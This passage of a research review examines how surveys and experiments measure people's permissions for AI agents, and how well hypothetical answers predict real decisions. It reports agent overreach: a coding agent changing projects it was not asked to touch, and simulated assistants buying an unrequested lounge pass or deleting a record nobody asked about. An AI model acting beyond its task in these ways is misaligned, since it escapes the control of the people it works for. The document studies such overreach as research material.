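A scenario survey compares whole situations rather than single features. Wheeler and colleagues assigned people at random to one of the five scenarios in each domain, so similar groups judged each scenario, but the scenarios themselves still differed in many ways. Booking a trip and suggesting a diagnosis differ in the data involved, the expertise required, the harm a mistake could do and how easily it could be fixed. Any of these differences could explain why people delegate more in travel than in health. The researchers chose scenarios to cover common activities, not to vary these features systematically.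 Each scenario also received only about 58 answers, which they considered too few for comparing individual tasks.

Wu and colleagues didn't vary most features independently either. They used a language model to generate realistic requests, each with tools and data that suited it. For travel requests, people chose "always share" 43.9% of the time when the tool was a calendar but only 17.8% when it was a cloud drive. For work requests, the calendar figure was 43.8%, so the domain seems to matter less here than what the agent would open. But in the travel questions the cloud drive always held documents such as passport scans, and people may have been reacting to those documents rather than to the drive. A factorial version would separate the two effects by putting a passport scan and a packing list in both the calendar and the drive.

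Researchers can also ask respondents to rate a task's features and then test which ratings go with wanting more automation. In Wheeler and colleagues' regression, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with wanting 0.47 points more automation. Wanting the AI to lead (0.20 per point), having used AI for the task before (0.16) and expecting to save money (0.07 per point) also went with wanting more. Worry that life would become less fulfilling went with wanting slightly less (−0.08 per point). These are associations between answers the same person gave about the same scenario. Someone who likes the idea of delegating a task may report more trust for that reason, and wanting an AI to lead is close to wanting it to do more.

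Privacy concern had almost no association with preference for automation in the same model (0.003, 95% interval −0.036 to 0.043), but privacy may still matter. The model holds trust constant, so if privacy worries make people delegate less by lowering their trust in an agent, the privacy figure doesn't include that effect. The model also removes average differences between domains, and mental health had both the least automation and the joint-highest privacy concern. Privacy can't fully explain the domain differences, because finance had equally high concern but a middling preference for automation. An experiment that changed only the data in a scenario would show the effect of privacy more clearly.

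*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study with a working agent, has the same problem. In it, 20 university students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to complete five tasks chosen to differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. Demand for approval was strongest for the email task, at 4.65 out of 5, even though its stakes were only moderate. A high-stakes task that students could check did not produce the same reaction. The researchers suggest that people become wary when an action is both irreversible and visible to others.

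That reading is plausible, and better grounded than most because the students saw the agent act. But it depends on an interaction between reversibility and visibility. To test it, a study would have to vary the two features in every combination, and five different everyday tasks can't provide those combinations.

### Delegating the work but keeping the decision

Respondents in Wheeler and colleagues' survey who wanted any AI involvement also described how the AI should do the task. A researcher coded 2,156 of these descriptions and found requests for help or collaboration in 66.2%, requests for the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%, and both in 25.6%. Wheeler and colleagues describe the typical preference as bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval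 before confirming any appointment".

The evidence for this preference is weaker than the first two percentages suggest. Only 8.8% of descriptions explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person, and someone who asks an AI to "help" with a task may not want to approve its actions. But people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind, so many of the remaining 91% might also have said they wanted to approve the AI's actions if asked directly.

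A direct question produces much higher figures. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, reports results from the sixth round of its Global Dialogues survey. About eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. In a reply to a reader, the organisation described the sample as 1,000 people from around 70 countries, stratified to be representative.

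This study has the broadest sample of those covered here, but its question can't guide individual permission rules. The published summary gives a single figure for money, medical suggestions and family logistics, and it omits the question's exact wording. It also describes the settings as high-stakes, and people who agree that agents should ask when the stakes are high may disagree about which actions are high-stakes. The summary doesn't report that the survey varied features of the situations independently.

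People may also be more willing to let an agent do a risky task if it must get approval first. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on a November 2025 forum where 503 people from the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed agents in small groups. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but open to them with safeguards such as approval before the agent finalised an action. The organisers did not vary the safeguards at random, so the forum can't show how much approval itself changed people's views.

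For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers graded open-ended answers from 448 software developers on five levels of AI autonomy. They analysed willingness to let the AI act separately from willingness to let it make decisions, which avoids treating "more automation" as a single quantity. However, they related these levels to the developers' own appraisals of their tasks, which they measured but did not manipulate.

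### What software practitioners would refuse

Software practitioners deal with permission requests more often than most people, because coding agents ask to edit files and run commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and used the results to write a survey. Of the 115 people who took it, 107 answered the questions about permissions by selecting items from lists.

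| Permission or circumstance | Answer | Share selecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
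| Administrator ("root") access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Many practitioners hesitate to let agents delete things, but fewer than a quarter rule it out, so requiring agents to ask first would suit most of them better than a ban. More than half rule out administrator access, which gives an agent control over the whole computer. These figures come from a convenience sample recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so they may not apply to practitioners in general.

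The lists don't vary features independently, and respondents have to fill in details that the short items leave out. Someone who selects "deleting files" may be thinking of an irreplaceable folder or a temporary file. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make an agent's mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues conclude from the interviews that reversibility shapes permission decisions, and recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. The interviews make reversibility a good candidate for a vignette factor, but the survey did not test it.

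The missing context may also explain a large gap between this survey and the one by Wu and colleagues. In this survey, 58.9% of practitioners would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Wu and colleagues' respondents chose "never share" in only 5.7% of decisions about an email tool for travel and 10.4% of those about one for work. The two groups differ, but so do the questions. A coding agent seldom needs to read anyone's email, whereas the assistant in the other study needed email to carry out a request. People who say "never" in the abstract may choose "ask", or even "allow", when they can see a reason for the access.

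People can also accept a permission but object to how an agent uses it. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. A survey limited to types of access will miss this kind of overreach.

### Data the task does not need

Wu and colleagues did manipulate their scenarios in one respect, by having the assistant ask for unnecessary data along with the data it needed in five of the 20 permission questions. The researchers had also asked respondents which data a request required, so they could compare what people thought was necessary with what they permitted.

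| Was the data needed? | Did the respondent think so? | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% |
| No | Yes | 78.2% |
| No | No | 37.5% |

Wu and colleagues describe the 78.2% as cases in which the agent presented unnecessary data as necessary, and infer that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. But the figure applies only to data that the respondents themselves considered necessary. They may have shared it because they misjudged on their own what the task required. To measure the agent's influence, researchers would need a second group to judge the same data without a request from the agent.

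Whether an item was "needed" also depends on the researchers' list of what each tool requires. Some of the unnecessary sharing was fairly harmless, such as the workspace name, which respondents shared in 88.9% of cases where it wasn't needed. They were more careful with a child's name, which they withheld 65.1% of the time, and with passport information (54.0%). Still, the table suggests that an "ask" rule protects people from unnecessary sharing only when they can tell that it is unnecessary, and even then they shared the data more than a third of the time.

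### Studies that vary features independently

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a fully crossed study of agent actions. They asked 169 US adults about messages that reveal private information. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a survivor of partner violence. For each scenario, OpenAI's o3 model generated nine messages that combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, and the researchers reviewed and lightly edited them. The mildest version mentions only that "a friend" has a healthier routine, while the most revealing names her, the park where she jogs and the support meeting she attended. Respondents said yes or no to every message in about ten scenarios.

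The researchers also randomly assigned each respondent the role of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information was at issue. Half the respondents read that the sender was writing the message, and the other half read that the sender's AI assistant was sending it automatically.

*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same answers, reports that acceptance fell from 73.8% for the vaguest anonymous message to 29.2% for the most detailed message with a name. Because the study includes every combination of detail and identifiability, their effects can be separated. When the message was about someone other than the sender, the effect of identifiability was roughly three times as strong as that of detail. When senders shared their own information, the two effects were about equal.

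Delegation to an AI had no significant overall effect, but this result is imprecise because it comes from comparing different people. For messages about the sender, the estimate corresponds to a fall in acceptance from 50% to 37% for a typical respondent, with a 95% interval from about 25% to slightly above 50%. The study therefore doesn't show that people judge an agent's disclosures as they would a person's.

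Names mattered more when an AI sent the message. If an AI sent fully identifiable messages, recipients accepted 28 to 30 percentage points fewer of those in which senders shared information about themselves, and 13 to 15 points fewer of those about other people. But recipients accepted 14 to 16 points more of the detailed but anonymous messages about other people when an AI sent them. Averaging all nine messages would partly cancel these opposite shifts, so a default based on the average would be too loose for messages with names and too strict for some without them.

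The sizes of these shifts are less certain than the reported tests suggest. Each combination of role and sender had only about 28 people, and a few unusually strict respondents could affect the results for many scenarios. The main statistical model also assumes that names matter equally to everyone within a group. The direction of the shifts is more credible than their size, because the pattern in the model is the same for messages about the sender and messages about others.

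Guo and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios that violate privacy norms, so the overall acceptance rate of 50% does not estimate how much people would let agents disclose in general. They also highlighted names and details in the messages and told respondents to focus on them, which may have made both seem more important than they would in ordinary reading. The study did not vary stakes or reversibility.

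Two other studies used crossed designs but did not measure which actions people would permit an agent to take. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) combined three types of personalisation with three levels of agent autonomy, and measured privacy concern, trust and willingness to use the agent across about 450 responses. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* used the full factorial method on a larger scale, with seven factors and 30 vignettes for each of 300 people, but its vignettes concerned the sharing of ChatGPT conversations. A study of that size could vary an agent's actions instead.

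### How consistent one person's answers are

Guo and colleagues also compared sets of nine answers. Two sets from the same person about different scenarios agreed on 64% of the messages, on average. Sets from two people who judged the same scenario in the same role and condition agreed on 59%. Since respondents accepted about half the messages, random answers with the same acceptance rates would agree slightly more than half the time. A person's answers about one scenario therefore help only a little in predicting their answers about another.

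Wu and colleagues found more consistency, which encouraged them to build a model that predicts a user's permissions. About 85% of their respondents either allowed every entertainment request or refused every one, and a similar share did so for smart homes. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% were that consistent. Part of the difference is probably because nearly everyone allows nearly everything in entertainment, which makes most people's answers uniform. Prediction is harder in finance and travel, where a wrong guess could expose a bank account or a passport.

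## Do answers about hypothetical scenarios predict real decisions?

Comparisons with real behaviour suggest that surveys often give inaccurate estimates of how many people will do something but can show which features of a situation influence them. There are important exceptions, especially in hiring, where surveys have failed to detect discrimination that employers practised. One person's answers only weakly predict that person's later decision. None of these comparisons involved an AI agent, but surveys about agents have the same problem, because most respondents judge actions that no agent is about to take.

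### How hypothetical bias arises

In the invented booking survey, a respondent can choose "ask" without being interrupted, whereas a user who chooses it must later stop work, read the request and decide. A respondent can also choose "allow" without risking $200 on a first-aid course. The lack of interruptions makes people look too cautious and the lack of risk makes them look too permissive, so it is hard to predict which way their answers will be wrong.

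A vignette also simplifies the information. It states plainly that the user can't cancel, while a real booking page may put that fact in the small print. People also predict their own behaviour poorly, even in familiar situations. *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* (Petzold and Wolbring, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47, so intentions accounted for about 22% of the variation in behaviour. People meet obstacles or lack the means to do what they intended, and a more realistic vignette would not change that.

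A uniform shift in the answers changes the levels but not the effect, as in the file-deletion example. Other distortions change the effect too, as the invented figures below show. In this example, users making real decisions approve 80% of the bookings they can cancel and 60% of those they can't.

| | Can cancel | Cannot cancel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
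| Survey in which all answers shift towards caution | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Survey in which half the respondents always choose "ask" | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Survey in which everyone notices the cancellation terms | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

The last row shows what happens if half of real users overlook the terms and approve 80% of the bookings they can't cancel, while the other half notice the terms and approve 40%. Overall, they approve 60%. Everyone in the survey reads the sentence about cancelling, so the effect appears twice as large there as it is among real users.

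### Votes on Swiss citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes as a benchmark for survey experiments, because the researchers knew which facts the voters had seen. The applicant's origin mattered most by far. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

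In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities, and analysed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats. In four formats, respondents accepted or rejected each applicant. These formats showed applicants singly or in pairs, and described them in either a short paragraph (a vignette) or a table (which the researchers call a conjoint). The fifth format, called forced choice, made respondents choose one of two applicants. Students and staff at a large university in Zurich later answered the forced-choice version.

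| Format | Average error in effects | Largest error | Correlation with real pattern | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tables | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 | 56% |
| Paired tables, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 | – |
| Paired vignettes | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 | 63% |
| Single table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 | 72% |
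| Forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 | – |

To calculate the correlations, the researchers used each format's estimated effects to predict how often voters would reject each real applicant, then compared these predictions with ones based on the effects in the real votes.

The paired tables reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single vignette showed no statistically significant effect of origin, although it most resembled the leaflet. Its average error was only 4 points, but most attributes barely influenced the real votes, so a survey that found no effects at all would also have had a small average error.

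Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired formats worked better mainly because respondents paid more attention. Respondents spent about 60% more time on the paired tasks, and fewer of them accepted every applicant. Accepting everyone shrinks all the effects, as in the invented example, but it probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the formats. With paired tables, 44% of respondents rejected at least one applicant, compared with 28% for single vignettes. If that had been the only difference, the single vignettes should still have shown an origin penalty about 64% as large as the paired tables did, or roughly 11 points. Seeing two applicants side by side may also have made their origins more noticeable.

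All the formats misjudged the rejection rate. The paired tables predicted 21%, but the real rate was 37%. The forced-choice format came closest, but only because it fixes the rate at 50%. A survey about agents could borrow the better format by showing two actions side by side and asking for a separate answer, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each. The Swiss results suggest that this might improve the estimated effects, but they give no reason to trust the estimated share of people choosing each answer.

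The ten-year gap between the votes and the survey made this a demanding test. But few real decisions come with a leaflet that lists the relevant facts in a fixed order, and a person responding to an agent's request may have to look for those facts.

### A misdirected email

Petzold and Wolbring compared intentions with behaviour by randomly assigning 280 students to a survey or a real situation. In the real situation, 140 students received an email meant for somebody else, in which a foundation awarded that person a scholarship and asked for confirmation within a month. The other 140 saw pictures of such emails and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to tell the sender about the mistake. The scholarship was worth either €897 or €100 a month, and the intended recipient had either a German or an Arabic name.

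In the survey, 66.5% said they would definitely reply, but 37.9% of the students who were sent the real email did so, a gap of 29 points. The gap grows to 51 points if the average rating of 8.94 is read as an 89% chance of replying, so its size depends heavily on how the researcher converts ratings into predictions. Hypothetical bias may not explain the whole gap, since some of the real emails may have gone to spam. The survey also told respondents that the email was "obviously misdirected", which the other students had to notice for themselves.

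The effects in the survey and the real decisions agreed better. The larger scholarship raised the real reply rate by about 20 percentage points, and the name made no significant difference. In the survey, too, the amount mattered and the name did not, but the effect of the amount was only 0.31 on the 11-point scale, equivalent to about 3 percentage points. Most students had already chosen the top rating and could not go higher for the larger scholarship. The same could happen in a permission survey if nearly everyone chose "ask" for every vignette.

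The study was too small to establish whether the effects differed in size. The 95% interval for the real effect of the larger scholarship runs from about 3 to 38 points. A researcher could have learned from this survey that the stakes matter, but not how much they matter.

### Job applications in Germany

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, ran a larger test that used the same employers in a field experiment and a survey. In 2022 they sent 3,002 fictitious applications for real apprenticeships, one per employer, and recorded which ones led to an invitation to an interview or an assessment. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to an online survey, without revealing that they had sent the earlier applications. Of these employers, 480 (16%) completed the survey.

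The researchers tried to make the survey realistic. Each of its eight applicants had a short cover letter, a CV, a photo and a school certificate. Employers first rated how likely they were to invite each applicant, then saw all eight together and made a yes-or-no decision about each. This produced 3,840 decisions.

| | Field experiment | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |
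| Effect of a Turkish name instead of a German one | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of having started college and dropped out | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

The survey's overall invitation rate was close to the field rate, but the survey did not predict either effect correctly, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The close match was partly luck, because a quarter of the survey's applicants had a lower school certificate that none of the field applicants had, and employers invited them less often. Without them, the survey rate would have been about 61%.

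The survey was wrong about education as well as ethnic discrimination. It showed a penalty for dropping out of college, whereas the field experiment showed, if anything, a small advantage. The 8-point difference between the two estimates was statistically significant. The researchers had expected employers to hide ethnic discrimination in the survey but to answer honestly about education, because distinguishing between applicants by education is socially acceptable.

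Analysing subsets of the answers did not make them match real decisions any better either. The researchers divided employers into thirds by their tendency to present themselves favourably, by the time they spent on each applicant and by their attitude to surveys. A Turkish name had no significant effect in any of these groups. They also tried using only employers who alone decided whom to hire, only those who found the applicants typical, or only the first applicant each employer saw, with no improvement. Some of these checks are weak. The last one, for instance, used just 480 answers, so its margin of error for the effect of the name is about 9 points either way, too wide to reliably distinguish a 7-point penalty from none. The full survey's margin of about 2 points is narrow enough to do so.

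### Was the German comparison fair?

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the two experiments were too different to compare. The field applicants all had average grades and a middling family background, but the survey varied both and included applicants with the lower school certificate. Respondents tend to pay more attention to factors with more levels, or more extreme ones, and less to other factors, so an employer comparing good grades with poor ones might give less weight to a name. By Pickett's count, only 310 of the 3,840 survey applicants (8%) matched the field applicants in grades, background and education, and employers judged 272 of those 310 after seeing at least one applicant who did not match.

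He also objects that the names and photos differed, that only the field applications explained why the applicant was moving, and that survey respondents knew researchers could identify them. The earlier fake application might have changed how employers responded to the survey.

Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that the argument about factor levels "has some validity", but that real applicants also compete with others whose grades and backgrounds vary, and no researcher controls that pool. Forster and Neugebauer included the lower certificate because people who hold it apply for these jobs. They used new names and photos because the same employers would have recognised the old ones. When they adjusted the survey results for first names or photos, the estimated effects hardly changed. The distance between the applicant's current home and the job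 made no difference in the field experiment, which suggests that the story about moving did not matter much.

Some of these answers to the objections are stronger than others. The adjustment for first names applies only to the survey. The field experiment used a single name for each combination of ethnicity and gender, so its 7-point penalty could partly reflect something else about those four names. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because earlier field research in Germany found a penalty of similar size.

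The objection about factor levels is harder to dismiss. Forster and Neugebauer repeated their analysis using only survey applicants with average grades and a middling background, and the results still did not match. But also requiring the same education leaves only 310 applicants, and the margin of error of about 11 points either way is too wide to show whether a closely matched survey would have found the 7-point penalty. Restricting the analysis also can't remove the influence of the other applicants employers had seen.

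The original conclusion that factorial surveys "are not suited for studying hiring behavior" is therefore too broad to rest on one study. Still, anyone who had used this survey to predict what these employers would do would have missed the discrimination and got the direction of the education effect wrong, and few surveys reproduce the real decision this carefully. If Pickett is right that the extra grades and certificates caused the failure, a survey of agent permissions has a similar problem, because its designer must also choose a range of costs and risks without knowing exactly what users will encounter.

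### Other hiring studies and the role of norms and costs

The best-known earlier comparison, Pager and Quillian's *Walking the Talk?* (2005), compared employers' answers in a telephone survey with their treatment of applicants in a field experiment. Employers who said they were more likely to hire someone with a criminal record were no more likely to respond favourably to such an applicant in practice. The survey also showed no difference between Black and white applicants with a record, but the field experiment showed a large one. But Forster and Neugebauer note that the survey asked about hiring, while the field experiment recorded invitations to return for an interview. Pickett adds that it's hard to remember a detailed vignette read out over the telephone.

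Forster and Neugebauer also describe a 2020 study by Wulff and Villadsen that found ethnic hiring discrimination in a field experiment but not in a survey of an online panel. *Behavioral Validity in Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025), in *Field Methods*, compares a factorial survey with a field experiment on the recruitment of disadvantaged groups.

But surveys do not always hide unequal treatment. Krogh (2023), in *Unequal?*, used a field experiment and a survey to study how Danish employers treat wheelchair users. In the field experiment, two similar fictitious applicants applied for each of 600 vacancies, and mentioning a wheelchair reduced the rate of positive responses from 17.0% to 7.7%. In the survey, employers also said they were much less likely to hire a wheelchair user. The effects were in the same direction, though their sizes can't be compared because the two methods measured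 different outcomes. Many of the employers Krogh interviewed were worried about the accessibility of their workplace. They may have been willing to admit a preference because they could give a practical reason for it.

Möller and Petzold's 2026 review of 16 validation studies, *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, gives a broader explanation. They classified each study by the strength of the social norms involved and how much people stood to lose by acting. Where people had little to lose or norms were weak, surveys often identified the right influences but overstated how many people would act. Where people had much to lose and norms were strong, as in hiring, surveys tended to get both the influences and the numbers wrong. An employer can easily say they would treat every applicant equally, but may believe that doing so carries a risk.

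The pattern is plausible, and it fits the misdirected email, which took little effort to answer. But the classification was based on studies whose results were already known, so it needs testing on new ones. It is also unclear how to classify agent permissions. Approving a request takes only one click, but reading it carefully takes more effort, and many people probably feel they ought to do so. A survey might therefore predict which features worry people but overstate how carefully they will check for them.

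### Predicting one person's decision

The Swiss study could not test predictions about individuals because the votes were secret. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) could test such predictions in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* because they followed the same people from a survey to a real request for their data.

In May 2022, 1,000 Hungarians each rated 12 vignettes about donating their social media data to research. Nine months later, the researchers invited the same people to donate their data to a real project. Of the 769 who were still on the panel and had the necessary accounts, 62% consented and 21% donated their data. For each person, the researchers averaged the ratings of the vignettes whose payment was closest to the real one.

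The correlation between this score and donation was 0.28, so the score accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated. Of the people who had given the lowest score, 7.7% donated, compared with 34.7% of those who had given the highest. The survey could therefore identify a group that was several times more likely to donate, but about two thirds of that group did not donate.

Donating was much harder than answering a permission prompt. Participants had to download their files from Facebook and Google, upload them to another site and complete a long questionnaire. About a quarter of those invited gave up during the upload. Consenting to donate is closer to approving an agent's request, but the survey predicted consent no better than donation, with a correlation of 0.25. A shorter gap between survey and request might have helped. Kmetty and Stefkovics cite a study that asked people for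 their Facebook data immediately after a survey. About 80% said they were willing and only about a third completed the donation, but similar characteristics predicted willingness and donation.

In the Hungarian study, answers about hypothetical scenarios did not predict real decisions. Education was not significantly associated with stated willingness to donate data, yet fewer than 10% of people with the least education donated, compared with more than 30% of those with degrees. People who worried about companies collecting their data were less likely to be willing and less likely to donate, but the difference was larger for willingness. A company that used such a survey to decide which users want strict data permissions could give too much weight to general attitudes to privacy.

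These differences are between kinds of people, and they don't show whether the survey estimated the effects of the vignettes' features correctly. The real project had only one basic design, so the researchers could not test whether paying more, for example, would have increased actual donations as much as it increased stated willingness. Answers to the vignettes with payments closest to the real one predicted donation slightly better than the average answer across all 12. For agents, this suggests predicting a user's decision about a payment more from their answers about similar payments than from their general caution.

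### Willingness to pay and attempts at repair

Economists have measured hypothetical bias for decades by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the purchase is real. Estimates of its size vary widely. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of only 1.35 in 28 studies, though a few extreme results pulled the average much higher. For consumer goods, *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) put the average overstatement at 21%. It was larger for indirect methods, which include conjoint experiments,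 than for direct questions about price.

None of these ratios can be used to correct permission surveys. They measure how much people overstate what they would pay, but people who say an agent should ask them first may be overstating their caution. If so, the share who choose "allow" is already too low, and dividing it by 1.35 would make the error worse.

The simplest attempted fix is a warning, which economists call "cheap talk". Before asking the question, the researcher explains that people tend to answer differently when no money is at stake and asks respondents to answer as if the decision were real. *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Cummings and Taylor, 1999) found that a long warning brought hypothetical answers into line with real ones. *Do Explicit Warnings Eliminate the Hypothetical Bias in Elicitation Procedures?* (List, 2001) tested the approach in sports card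 auctions and found that it worked for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers.

Researchers who warn respondents about bias also have to specify its direction. If they say that most people are less cautious in practice, they will probably get more permissive answers, whether or not the original answers were too cautious. They would therefore need evidence from real decisions before writing the warning.

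Another remedy is to tell people truthfully that their answers may have effects. In *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014), people voted on a proposal that would require them to pay, with different chances that the vote would be binding. They voted similarly whether the vote was certain to be binding or only might be, but supported the proposal more often when the vote was purely hypothetical. An agent company could tell respondents that their answers may have effects if it really intended to use the survey to set its defaults. But one respondent among thousands has little influence on a default, and may not feel that their answer matters.

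Real incentives give respondents a personal stake in their answers. *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) asked customers in a Chinese restaurant to choose between set dinners. Some made only hypothetical choices, while others knew they might receive and pay for a dinner they had chosen. The researchers then used these choices to predict which dinner each customer would pick from a new menu. The predictions were right for 48% of the customers with real incentives and 26% of the others.

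An equivalent study for agents would use respondents' answers as the permission rules in a task they then have to complete. They would face the interruptions if they chose "ask" for everything, or have to live with the agent's mistakes if they chose "allow". This would add the consequences that hypothetical questions lack, but only for actions researchers can safely let an agent carry out. Deleting someone's only copy of a file, for example, would have to remain hypothetical or involve a file created for the study.

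## Do people approve what they said an agent should not do?

In an experiment by Yan, people approved 24 of 56 requests to take actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. But the assistant was simulated, so those approvals were almost as hypothetical as the survey answers. Users of a real product, Anthropic's Claude Code, approve nearly every request, but a test with paid participants suggests that many people approve commands without reading them properly. So an approval that contradicts a survey answer doesn't necessarily show that the survey answer was wrong.

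### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry in August 2026. They received $10 for a session that averaged about 11 minutes. They first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do, two in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The possible answers were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never".

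Participants then supervised the assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested. Everyone saw the same actions, but each participant had one of three permission designs.

| Group | People | How permission worked | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
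|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 34 | The person allowed or denied every action. | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model review | 44 | A model let eight actions run and referred ten, including all the overreach, to the person. | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules | 35 | The person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category beforehand. | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the rules group joined in a later recruitment round that offered only that design, but the result was similar without them.

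The rules blocked so few overreach actions because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Those rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions to participants for a decision, and participants approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 actions run automatically, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

Some people may have chosen "ask" because it was the middle option, but "never" rules also had a drawback, since they blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked no required actions, because every action in that category was overreach. Participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

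### How well earlier answers matched later decisions

Yan reports that outcomes agreed with people's earlier preferences 75.2% of the time in the approval group and 74.1% in the model-review group. The meaning of these figures depends on how the analysis scored "Ask me first", which Yan doesn't explain. "Do it automatically" clearly matches an action that ran, and "Never" matches one that didn't. But someone who chose "Ask me first" got what they wanted as soon as the assistant asked, whether they then approved or denied the action.

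If every case where someone answered "Ask me first" and the assistant asked counts as a match, 75% agreement could arise by chance. Suppose half the answers are "Ask me first" and the assistant asks each time, so that half matches automatically. If people decided the other cases by tossing a coin, half of those would match too, for a total of 50 + 25 = 75%. The reported agreement therefore can't be read as the survey's accuracy.

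The comparison is clearer in the rules group, because Yan separately reports what people did after answering "Never". Six of the seven overreach actions had a counterpart among the eight questions; the exception was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Those six actions produced 168 requests for approval in this group. The second row below is calculated by subtraction from Yan's totals.

| Earlier answer | Requests | Approved |
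|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 56 | 24 (43%) |
| "Ask me first" or "Do it automatically" | 112 | 78 (70%) |

The earlier answers had some predictive value, since people approved actions they had ruled out 27 percentage points less often than other actions. The margin of error on that difference is about 16 points either way, and somewhat more after accounting for the same person making several decisions. But "Never" predicted individual decisions poorly. People approved such actions nearly as often as they denied them, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one.

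### Why the 24 approvals are hard to interpret

The 56 cases are a selected group, because each required a person to answer "Never" to a question about an action and then choose "ask" as the rule for its category. If the person chose "never" as the rule instead, the software blocked the action without asking, so the case was not counted. If nearly all of the 31 overreach actions blocked this way had also followed an earlier "Never", the share of "Never" answers that ended in approval would be just under 30% rather than 43%. The other two groups would allow a fairer test, since everyone in them decided on all seven overreach actions, but Yan gives this breakdown only for the rules group.

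These people had also softened their position before the assistant asked them for anything. In 22 cases, a participant answered "Never" to both questions in a category, or "Do it automatically" to both. Participants set the corresponding rule in only 11 of those cases. Part of the gap therefore appeared between two sets of answers given a few minutes apart, with no agent at work. This is sensible, because a question described one example, whereas a rule had to cover a whole category, including deletions the person might want.

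The wording also changed. One question described an assistant that chose, without being asked, to "permanently delete an old record of yours". During the simulated day, the request read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". All five questions about overreach said that the user had not asked for the action, but none of the requests did. Participants had to remember what the day's tasks covered and notice that the deletion was not among them. Some may have approved an action because they forgot it was uninvited, not because they had changed their minds about uninvited actions.

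The questions also ended with phrases such as "Should it delete it on its own?" A person could answer "Never" to mean that the assistant should never do this without asking, and then approve the deletion when asked without contradicting themselves. On the same page, Yan defined "Never" as blocking the action, but it's hard to know how many participants relied on that definition rather than on the question's wording.

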